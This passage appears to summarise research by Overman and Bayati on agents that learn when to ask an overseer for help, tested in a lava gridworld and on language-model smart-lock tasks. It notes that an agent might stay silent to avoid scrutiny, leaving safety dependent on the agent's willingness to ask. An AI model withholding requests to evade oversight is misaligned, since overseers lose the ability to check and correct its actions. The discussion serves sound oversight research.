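In one test, a simulated agent had to cross a grid containing lava. The simulated overseer didn't know where the agent was going and could only pick a random move that avoided the lava. The agent and overseer still learned to ask and check near the lava but not elsewhere, and the agent reached its goal without entering the lava. In the other test, language models played both agent and overseer on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and training reduced the number of safety violations. No people acted as overseers in either test, so the results don't show how fatigue would affect the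 arrangement.

An agent may know things about its own plans that an outside evaluator can't see, which could make its requests for help a better guide than a confidence score. But an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask, and an agent might also stay silent to avoid scrutiny. Overman and Bayati deliberately rule out intervention when the agent acts alone, so safety in their model depends on the agent's willingness to ask. A developer using this arrangement would still need to check some actions at random, including ones where the agent didn't ask for help.
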